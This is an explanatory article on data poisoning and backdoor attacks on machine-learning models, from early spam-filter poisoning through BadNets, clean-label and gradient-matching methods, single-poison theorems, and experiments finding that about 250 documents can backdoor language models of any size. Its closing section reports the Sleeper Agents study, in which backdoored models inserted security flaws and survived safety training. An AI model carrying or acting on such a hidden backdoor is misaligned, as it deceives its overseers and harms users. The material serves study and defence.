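# Data poisoning and training-pipeline attacks on machine-learning models

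## How does an attack on training differ from an adversarial example?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A website, for instance, can gather comments that people have marked harmful or harmless and train a filter to reproduce those judgements. The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting those comments to running the filter on the website's servers. An attacker who can tamper with any of these steps may be able to plant a fault in the filter. Data poisoning adds or alters training examples, while code poisoning alters the software that trains the model. An attacker can also tamper with the deep-learning compiler, which translates a trained model into fast code for particular hardware.

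Such attacks predate today's large models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature is called a backdoor, and the feature is called the trigger.

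### The pipeline and its entry points

The website collects comments and labels from its own moderators, from public datasets or from the open web. Engineers throw out duplicates and junk, set some comments aside for testing and convert the rest into numbers. Training then runs as a loop. The software draws a batch, a small group of comments, and the filter gives each comment a probability *p* of being harmful. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used a common version for their toxic-comment classifiers:

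loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". For a harmful comment, the loss is about 0.11 when *p* = 0.9 and about 2.30 when *p* = 0.1.

Next the software adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model. For each weight it computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and applies one rule:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

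If a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is −2, increasing the weight slightly would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70. Training repeats this update for every weight on each batch. The update rule doesn't check whether the labels are correct. If someone had relabelled the harmful comment as harmless, *p* = 0.9 would give a loss of 2.30 instead of 0.11, and the same rule would move the weights towards letting the comment through.

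When the loss stops falling, engineers test the filter on the comments they held back. They may then shrink it by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, before compiling it for the servers. An attacker can alter something at each stage.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter |
|---|---|
| Collection and labelling | Comments or labels, at the source or in the website's copy |
| Cleaning and splitting | Which comments stay in, and which go into the test set |
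| Batches | Which comments the software groups together, and in what order |
| Loss and weight update | The code that computes the loss, or settings such as the step size |
| Testing | The test comments, so that a fault does not show |
| Storage and quantisation | The finished weights |
| Compilation | The machine code that the compiler produces |
| Use | The device, the operating system or the incoming comment |

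*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed list, with 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The paper's own attack inserts a backdoor during compilation. The order of the stages matters to a defender because checking one stage cannot reveal a fault introduced later. An audit of the comments cannot find tampered training code, and a test run before compilation cannot find what the compiler adds.

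### Faults that the model already has

The incoming comment is the only entry point an attacker can use without access to how the filter was built. An adversarial example is an input altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on a fixed comment. The standard way to find an adversarial example uses the same arithmetic, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the comment to raise the loss.

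An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but words can't be changed by small amounts. The attack that Furniturewala and Zubiaga used therefore shifts the numerical representation of a comment a little and then maps the result to the nearest real words. In one of their examples, a sentence likening the reader's observations to those of "most imbeciles" went from being classified as toxic to non-toxic when the attack replaced "observations" with "terms".

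Such attacks can be unreliable. With full access to the weights, theirs succeeded on 33 to 69 per cent of 7,400 comments, depending on the model and the dataset. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to nearly zero, but that figure appears to cover only comments on which the attack had already worked. In the tests on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the 5,026 successes against one filter must have made it label harmless comments as toxic. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter needs it to label toxic comments as harmless.

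An attacker who cannot see the weights can still look for adversarial examples in other ways, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can send the filter many variants of a comment and observe the labels or scores it returns. The attacker can also train a substitute filter and find adversarial examples for it, which often work on the real filter too.

According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the maker of an adversarial example has to analyse the model to find an input feature that it treats as evidence for the wrong label, whereas a backdoor attacker introduces such a feature during training. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in systems that learn by trial and error, adds that in practice adversarial examples usually need specially calculated changes, while something as plain as a block of colour can trigger a backdoor.

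Researchers don't always use the terms this way. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses "backdoor" for an attack that applies a fixed transformation to the input to exploit biases already present in a deployed model. The attacker never touches the training pipeline, and nobody introduced the fault, so the attack is an adversarial example by the definitions used here.

### Three aims of a training attack

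The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case in which attackers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate email. A spam filter trained on these messages began to block legitimate email. The same method would make a comment filter reject ordinary conversation until the website switched it off. Owners usually notice these attacks because the standard accuracy figures drop.

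A targeted attack tries to cause an error on one chosen input or a handful. The attacker might want a particular defamatory post to get through without affecting the filter's other decisions. The post needs no trigger, but the attacker has to choose it before training, and the attack doesn't help later posts get through.

A backdoor is reusable. Any harmful comment that contains the trigger should pass, including comments that nobody had written when training took place. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, write the goal as the sum of two losses:

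total loss = loss on clean examples with their true labels + loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label

One set of weights has to keep both parts low. Li and colleagues call the preservation of normal function the key difference between backdoors and other poisoning. This does distinguish backdoors from attacks on overall accuracy, but a targeted attack also leaves most of the filter's behaviour intact. A backdoor differs from a targeted attack because its trigger also works on new inputs.

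### Two measures

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a poisoned filter labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary test comments correctly, a clean accuracy of 94 per cent. A tester then adds the trigger to 200 harmful comments, and the filter passes 190 of them as harmless, an attack success rate of 95 per cent. The tester needs to compare both figures with those of an untampered filter. If that filter labels 945 of the 1,000 correctly, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, which is small enough to be mistaken for chance. If it also passes 20 of the 200 triggered comments, the backdoor accounts for only 85 of the 95 percentage points. For a related reason, Clifford and colleagues report the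 drop in accuracy, which does not depend on how good the clean model was.

Li and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of the training data for a real toxic-comment detector and reached an attack success rate of at least 97 per cent. They measured the detector's normal function by how reliably it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one. Plain accuracy can make a filter look better than it is when harmful comments are rare. On Jigsaw's natural mix, in which 7.9 per cent of comments are toxic, Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured accuracies of 93 to 95 per cent, but a filter that passed every comment would be 92.1 per cent accurate. Their Jigsaw classifiers were 78 to 80 per cent accurate on a test set that was half toxic.

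### Why plant a backdoor when adversarial examples exist?

Attacking a model's training pipeline seems unnecessary if the model already has exploitable flaws. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make this argument against much of the earlier backdoor research, including their own starting point, the pixel-pattern backdoor in image classifiers. Other researchers had already found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an unmodified model misclassify almost any image when added to it. A pixel-pattern backdoor has the same effect, but the attacker must change the model during training as well as the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider it the weaker attack because it requires more access for the same result.

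Clifford and colleagues write that adversarial examples come with "no guarantee of their success", particularly when the model is already in service and the attacker can send it only a limited number of queries. With a backdoor, the attacker does the hard work before deployment. They can test the attack on a copy of the model and ideally need only one attempt on the live system.

The argument about queries is now weaker. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods that see only a model's outputs typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and some attacks that use substitute models send none to the target. A website that suspends an account after a few rejected comments would still stop a search of several hundred tries, but a patient attacker with many accounts might get through. The difference in reliability is a better argument. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's toxic-comment attack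 failed on roughly a third to two-thirds of comments even with access to the model's weights, while Li and colleagues' backdoor failed at most 3 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and data.

Attackers may not need reliability, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the changes. An attacker who can tolerate frequent failure and sometimes succeeds with such simple methods has little reason to infiltrate a training pipeline.

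Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the dispute into a quantity. They study pairs of clearly different inputs to which a model gives almost the same output, a mirror image of the usual adversarial example. Someone who trains the model can hide a secret in it that produces such a partner for any input. The strength of the backdoor is a ratio:

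backdoor strength = smallest output gap an outsider can find ÷ largest output gap the secret leaves

The outsider sees all the weights but has only realistic computing time. A ratio above 1 means that the planter can do something nobody else can. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the ratio is below 1 in a well-known earlier construction that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022. An outsider could therefore outperform the person who planted the backdoor, which is a mathematical version of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's complaint.

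They proved the reverse for their own construction, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the network's first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the guaranteed strength grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*, apart from slower-growing factors. The proof requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training, later layers that don't stretch or squeeze distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. It doesn't cover typical comment filters, because training usually adjusts their first layer too. The theorem establishes that a planted backdoor can be far more useful to an attacker than the flaws a model already has, but not that this is true of the backdoors in common use.

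Another reason to plant a backdoor is that some backdoors work without anyone altering the input, which an adversarial example requires. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered with the training code of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, so that it would label as positive any review that mentioned a certain director. The reviewers did not have to cooperate or know about the attack. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91 per cent, while the share of reviews naming the director that were labelled positive rose from 53 to 98 per cent. The 53 per cent probably reflects how many of those reviews were favourable anyway, so the backdoor added about 45 points.

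Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that similar backdoors could target toxic-comment filters. Such a backdoor might make a filter pass every abusive comment that names a particular politician, whoever writes it. The name has to be fairly rare in the data, because the filter cannot do both its real task and the attacker's on comments that contain it. An adversarial example could not achieve this, because the attacker does not control the comments. The case contradicts the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, in which backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

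*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack in which the trigger is the hardware running the model, not something in the input. Processors round numbers slightly differently, and the attack uses those differences to plant a backdoor that activates only on chosen hardware. A filter with this backdoor could block a comment on the engineers' test machine but pass the same comment on the machine that serves the public.

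## How can a few altered examples plant a backdoor?

Data collection is usually the easiest stage of the pipeline for an outsider to reach. If a website trains its filter on public comments, anyone can add to the training data by posting. Spam filters first made it a practical question how much an attacker can do with a small share of the data.

### From spam filters to stop signs

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks from a 2004 conference talk. Both targeted POPFile, a filter that scored messages by their words. In one, adding random words to spam got only 0.04 per cent of it delivered. In the other, 10,000 messages to a single user carried hidden images that sent a signal when a message got through, which revealed which added words helped. By the definitions used here, these were adversarial examples, because they aimed to disguise messages, not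 to corrupt the training data, though people called such tricks poisoning.

The same article describes a test that did corrupt the training data. The filter retrained itself on every message it received, and it judged a word partly by the share of spam that contained it. Graham-Cumming flooded it with spam messages that each contained one made-up word. These raised the total amount of spam without adding to the count for any real word, so the filter treated every real spam word as less suspicious. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

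Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, needed far fewer messages to make a popular filter, SpamBayes, block legitimate email. Leaving out a smoothing step, SpamBayes scored each word like this:

word score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate email containing it)

Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Its spam score is about 0.05, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.51. Nelson and colleagues put a whole English dictionary into each attack message, which raised the scores of nearly every word at once. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter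 was no longer worth using. The attack works because most words are rare, so a few messages can outweigh all the clean evidence about them.

The message count understates the attack's size. When attack messages made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original email. However, they were correctly labelled as spam.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did comparable damage with one example. A support vector machine separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 handwritten digits to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They added a digit with the wrong label and altered its pixels step by step, calculating which change would do the most harm. In their example runs, this one digit raised the error rate from 2–5 per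 cent to 15–20 per cent. They assumed an attacker who knew all the training data, which they admitted was generally unrealistic.

Those attacks made a model worse in general or blocked legitimate messages. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) instead wanted a backdoored model that passed every ordinary test. They imagined a customer who pays a contractor to train an image classifier, fixes the network's structure, and checks the result on pictures the contractor has never seen. The contractor, who is the attacker, controls everything else. The contractor copies a random share of the training pictures, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them a label of the contractor's choice, and trains the model on the originals and copies together.

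The simplest trigger Gu and colleagues used was one bright pixel in the corner of a picture of a handwritten digit. An untampered network read the digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of pictures with the trigger. It still worked when only 10 per cent of the training pictures were poisoned. In some runs they had to change the step size or the batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who can only contribute data could not do.

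Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner was dark in every clean picture. The training data therefore had no clean examples with a bright pixel there to contradict the poisoned ones.

They went on to traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a sticky note that made the classifier read stop signs as speed limits:

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
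|---|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The bomb-trigger backdoor lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points, a drop that the averages don't show. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed it. The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

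A contractor with full control of training is a demanding assumption. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, dropped it. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the clean data and can only slip a few pictures into the training set of a face-recognition system. To make the trigger hard to see, they blended a pattern into each picture:

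poisoned picture = *α* × pattern + (1 − *α*) × original picture

With *α* = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training pictures, which somebody might inspect, and make it stronger later, because the attack success rate rises with *α*. The attack success rate was above 80 per cent with 115 poisoned pictures when the pattern covered the whole picture. It exceeded 90 per cent with only 57 when the trigger was a pair of sunglasses blended in at *α* = 0.2.

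The 57 poisoned pictures made up roughly one in 10,000 of the dataset's approximately 600,000 pictures, but they all carried the name of the one person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 pictures each. For a person with an average number of pictures, the poison would make up about a tenth of the training pictures under that name. Anyone who looked through them would also have found pictures of other people, since the attack depends on wrong labels.

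### Poisoning as a two-level problem

All these attackers had to choose examples that would make training produce the weights they wanted. If *D* is the clean data and *P* the poison, the task is:

choose *P* to minimise *A*(*w*(*P*)), where *w*(*P*) = the weights that minimise the training loss on *D* and *P* together

*A* is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, *A* can be the two-part sum that Li and colleagues used. For an attack on one chosen input, *A* is the loss on that input with the wrong label. The problem has two levels because the attacker controls *P* but cares about *w*, which the victim's training determines.

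With a support vector machine, the attacker can compute *w*(*P*) exactly. The best boundary shifts smoothly as one training example moves, and Biggio and colleagues had a formula for the shift. Deep networks have no such formula, because their weights come from thousands of updates, each starting where the last ended. To learn how one pixel of the poison affects the final weights, the attacker would have to trace its influence through every update. The attacker also usually doesn't know the starting weights or the order of the batches, which are random.

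Approximations can also require a lot of computing. *MetaPoison* (Huang and colleagues, 2020) follows the poison's influence through only two updates at a time, but repeats the calculation on 24 copies of the network. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that MetaPoison takes about as much computing as 8,900 passes through the training data.

Gu and Chen avoided this difficulty by changing labels. If the attacker puts triggered examples with the attacker's label directly into *P*, the ordinary training loss already contains the part of *A* that rewards the backdoor, so training solves the attacker's problem without any extra calculation. The two-level problem becomes hard when every label has to look right, as would be the case if the website's moderators labelled each comment themselves.

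### Poison with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the example but leaves a label that a human checker would agree with. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this by feature collision. They wanted a network to misclassify one particular picture *t*, the target. They started from a picture *b* of the class they wanted the network to choose, and searched for a poison *x* that minimises:

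‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision, and the double bars measure distance. The term with *β* keeps the poison looking like *b*, so that a person checking it gives it *b*'s label. The other term brings the poison's *f*(*x*) close to the target's. If *b* shows a dog and *t* shows a fish, the poison looks like a dog to a person, but the network computes similar numbers for it and the fish. Training the network to classify the poison as a dog therefore tends to make it classify the fish as a dog too.

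Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer. A single poisoned picture among 1,801 training pictures was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They attributed the perfect success rate to the last layer having more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures. This let training fit every picture exactly, including the poisoned one.

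A single poison failed when training could change all the layers, because the earlier layers adjusted until the poison no longer resembled the target internally, and the network still classified the target correctly. Shafahi and colleagues instead used 50 poisons and overlaid a copy of the target on each, at up to 30 per cent strength. This made it harder for training to separate the target from the poisons, since they were all different pictures that contained a trace of it. The attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. The network had started from pretrained weights, however, and Geiping and colleagues report that feature collision works much less well when training starts from random weights.

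Their own method, gradient matching, was designed for that case. It uses the update rule, in which each training step moves the weights against the gradient. The attacker would like to train the network on the target with the wrong label, but cannot put that example into the data. Gradient matching alters correctly labelled pictures until they push the weights in nearly the same direction. It minimises:

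1 − cos(angle between the target's gradient and the poisons' combined gradient)

The value is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a small enough gradient step that lowers the loss on the poisons also lowers the loss on the target with its wrong label. Matching the gradients' sizes as well would be better for the attacker, but the sizes vary too much during training.

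The attacker needs one trained copy of the network and about as much computing as a single pass through the training data. One weakness is that the method matches gradients at one fixed set of weights, while the victim's weights keep changing during training. Geiping and colleagues made the poison more robust by randomly shifting, cropping and flipping the pictures during the search, and by keeping the best of several attempts. They were the first to make a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million pictures, misclassify a chosen target. They altered 0.1 per cent of the pictures, which is still more than a thousand, and changed no pixel's brightness by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

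Both methods are targeted attacks. Shafahi and Geiping sometimes call the result a backdoor, but it has no reusable trigger. The formula for *A* can include a trigger, because Geiping and colleagues write it as a sum over any number of targets, which could all be pictures with the same trigger. Text is harder to poison this way than pictures, because the attacker has to search for whole words that produce the right gradient.

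### One poison that any number of clean examples cannot cancel

A very small model shows when one example is enough. Imagine a comment filter that uses two features, the number of abusive words and the number of times a certain rare symbol appears. It computes:

score = *u* × abusive words + *v* × rare symbols

The label is +1 for harmful comments and −1 for harmless ones, and the filter blocks any comment with a score above 0. Ridge regression chooses the weights *u* and *v* by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, here with a strength of 1:

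loss = sum of (score − label)² over all comments + *u*² + *v*²

No clean comment contains the symbol. The attacker posts one comment with no abusive words and ten of the symbols, so its features are (0, 10). A moderator correctly labels it harmless, −1. Only two parts of the loss involve *v*, the poison's error and the penalty:

(10*v* + 1)² + *v*²

This is lowest where its slope, 20(10*v* + 1) + 2*v*, is zero, which gives *v* = −10/101, or about −0.099. Adding 20 of the symbols to an abusive comment therefore lowers its score by 20 × 0.099, or about 1.98. A comment that would have scored 1.2 now scores −0.78 and gets through.

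The poison doesn't change the scores of clean comments. They contain no symbols, so *v* doesn't affect them, and the poison contains no abusive words, so it doesn't affect *u*. The value of *v* is −10/101 whether there are a hundred clean comments or a hundred million.

The result depends on the symbol being unused. If the second feature were common, and 10,000 clean comments had values of +1 or −1 in it, unrelated to their abusive words or their labels, *v* would be −10/10,101, and a trigger of size 20 would lower the score by only 0.02. The effect also shrinks, even for an unused symbol, if the software averages the squared errors over *N* comments instead of adding them up and keeps the same penalty, because *v* becomes −10/(100 + *N*). With 10,000 comments in total, the attacker would need about 2,000 symbols to get the effect that 20 had in the original setup.

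### The one-poison theorem

In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result for linear regression and linear classification, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They conjecture that one poison example can plant a backdoor in any machine-learning model without much harm to its normal performance.

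The attacker chooses a direction in the data, which can be a single feature or a fixed mixture of several. The attacker doesn't see the clean examples but knows how many there are, how strong the penalty is, and the mean and variance of the clean data's total size in the chosen direction. The proof also assumes that labels and scores stay within known limits, that the poison gets into the training set, and that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger can be as large as necessary. To hit an exact score in linear regression, the attacker also needs some of the trained model's predictions.

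Under these assumptions, a large enough poison makes the model give every triggered input the attacker's label, with a probability as close to 1 as the attacker likes. To prove this by contradiction, suppose a model with the lowest loss has not learned the poison's label. Its gradient must be zero. But along the chosen direction, the poison's contribution to the gradient calculation grows with the square of the poison's size, while the clean examples' contribution grows only in proportion to that size. When the poison is large enough, its contribution exceeds the rest, so the gradient cannot be zero and the model cannot have the lowest loss.

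If the clean data never use the chosen direction, the poison has to satisfy:

size > √((1 − *φ*) / (*φC*))

*C* sets how heavily errors count relative to the penalty, and *φ* is how far the model's score for the poison may fall short of its label. In the ridge example, *C* is 1 and the filter gives the poison a score of −0.990, which is 1/101 short of its label of −1. Putting *φ* = 1/101 into the formula gives exactly 10, the number of symbols in the poisoned comment. Peinemann and colleagues also proved that, for unused directions, the poisoned and clean models agree on every clean input.

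In other directions the damage to normal accuracy is still limited, but the poison has to be larger. The size that the proof requires grows with the clean data's total size in that direction, and so usually with the number of clean examples. If 10,000 clean examples have an average size of 0.01 in the chosen direction and labels of +1 or −1, the poison needs a size of about 400, even with *φ* at one half and ignoring the variance. The attacker still needs only one example, but it is about 40,000 times as large in that direction as a typical clean one.

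Much smaller poisons worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues added one poisoned example to about 2,000 training messages from Spambase, a collection of word counts from real email. They placed it along the direction in which the data varied least. Accuracy on clean messages fell from 82.9 to 81.8 per cent, and the model gave all the triggered messages the attacker's label, while an untampered model did so for 18 per cent. On a dataset of phishing websites, accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points and the attack again worked every time.

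A linear model's features are fixed, so an unused direction stays unused throughout training, but a deep network learns its own features as it trains. Shafahi and colleagues saw a deep network learn features that separated a single poison from its target. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Manoj and Blum showed in 2021 that a model can hold a backdoor only if it has the capacity to learn more than its normal task. Deep networks have plenty of spare capacity, but this does not guarantee that one example will make them learn what the attacker wants.

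A 2026 revision of the work by Peinemann and colleagues extends the proof to some simple neural networks. The attacker also no longer has to search for a quiet direction, because when the data have many features, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean example. In experiments, a single poisoned example made the attack succeed every time in networks with three to five hidden layers, including one trained on 50,000 small pictures to tell vehicles from animals.

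These networks have no constant terms in their layers, so doubling the input doubles the output, which makes oversized triggers unusually powerful. For the vehicle-and-animal task, the trigger was about four times as large as the largest clean picture, probably too large for an ordinary image file to hold. Many modern networks have constant terms and also rescale the numbers that pass between layers, so oversized triggers may not work on them. Peinemann and colleagues consider their results most relevant to networks with very wide layers, which behave much like linear models because their internal features barely change during training. There is no comparable theorem for large language models, only experiments in which the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the training data grew.

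## How many poisoned documents does a language model need, and does later training remove the effect?

A website can build its comment filter on a language model that another company has already trained. Software splits each document into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict the next token. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is low when the real one had a high probability.

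Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually uses text from the web and produces a model that can only continue a document. Developers then turn this model into an assistant or agent through several shorter stages of post-training, using data they tend to choose more carefully. An attacker who posts text on the web may be able to influence pretraining but not post-training. The attacker's backdoor has to form despite a huge amount of clean text in pretraining and then persist through all the clean post-training.

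Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the corpus, the whole body of training text. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1 per cent of a trillion-token corpus, they must supply a billion tokens, or about 10,000 novels. On this view, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through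 each corpus and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over all tokens in the text)

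Here *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 per cent, the perplexity would be 100. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. The researchers looked at the outputs and judged that a rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed amount with the number of tokens an attacker would need to make up 0.1 per cent of the corpus.

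| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The largest model in the table was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. The models also acquired the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

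Model size and corpus size grew together in these runs. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text help test this explanation because they changed the corpus size but not the model size. The attack worked equally well in those runs, although the corpus varied only fourfold.

Clean text may matter so little because it doesn't contain the trigger, just as no clean comment in the ridge-regression example contained the rare symbol.

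The main experiment tested only gibberish output, which is easy to learn because the model doesn't have to understand a request or produce anything coherent. Such a backdoor could still be useful to a publisher, for instance, who could put the trigger on its web pages so that assistants fail when they read them. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

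### What the number depends on

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned documents made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the new data. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

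The researchers also took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from near the end, and trained each on batches containing only poisoned documents. With the step size held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though the copy from near the end had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest one.

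Four batches contained about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The difference in behaviours may explain part of this gap, but how the poison was packed into batches probably matters too. In other runs, models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a higher proportion of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. Packing 1,000 poisoned examples into one batch yields only one update. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a web corpus gets a separate update for almost every document, and so would need fewer of them.

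The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

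attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. Suppose *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000 and the attacker wants the same success rate. The logarithm of *n* rises from 3 to 5, so 0.86^*β* has to shrink to three-fifths of its previous value. The attacker therefore needs log(3/5) ÷ log(0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples for a hundredfold increase in data. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas could fit the same results, so this one is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

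They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The step size had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the step-size setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" as clean data grows, but it depends on the behaviour, the packing and the training settings, and an outside attacker controls only the behaviour.

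### Early evidence on persistence

Most people use language models only after post-training, so a backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive post-training to affect them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which made this a prominent concern, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have two backdoors. One made the model insert security flaws into code, and the other made it produce a hostile sentence. Both survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

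Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on a large amount of malicious data. Someone who can only post text on the web cannot do this. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it did not show that web text can establish one.

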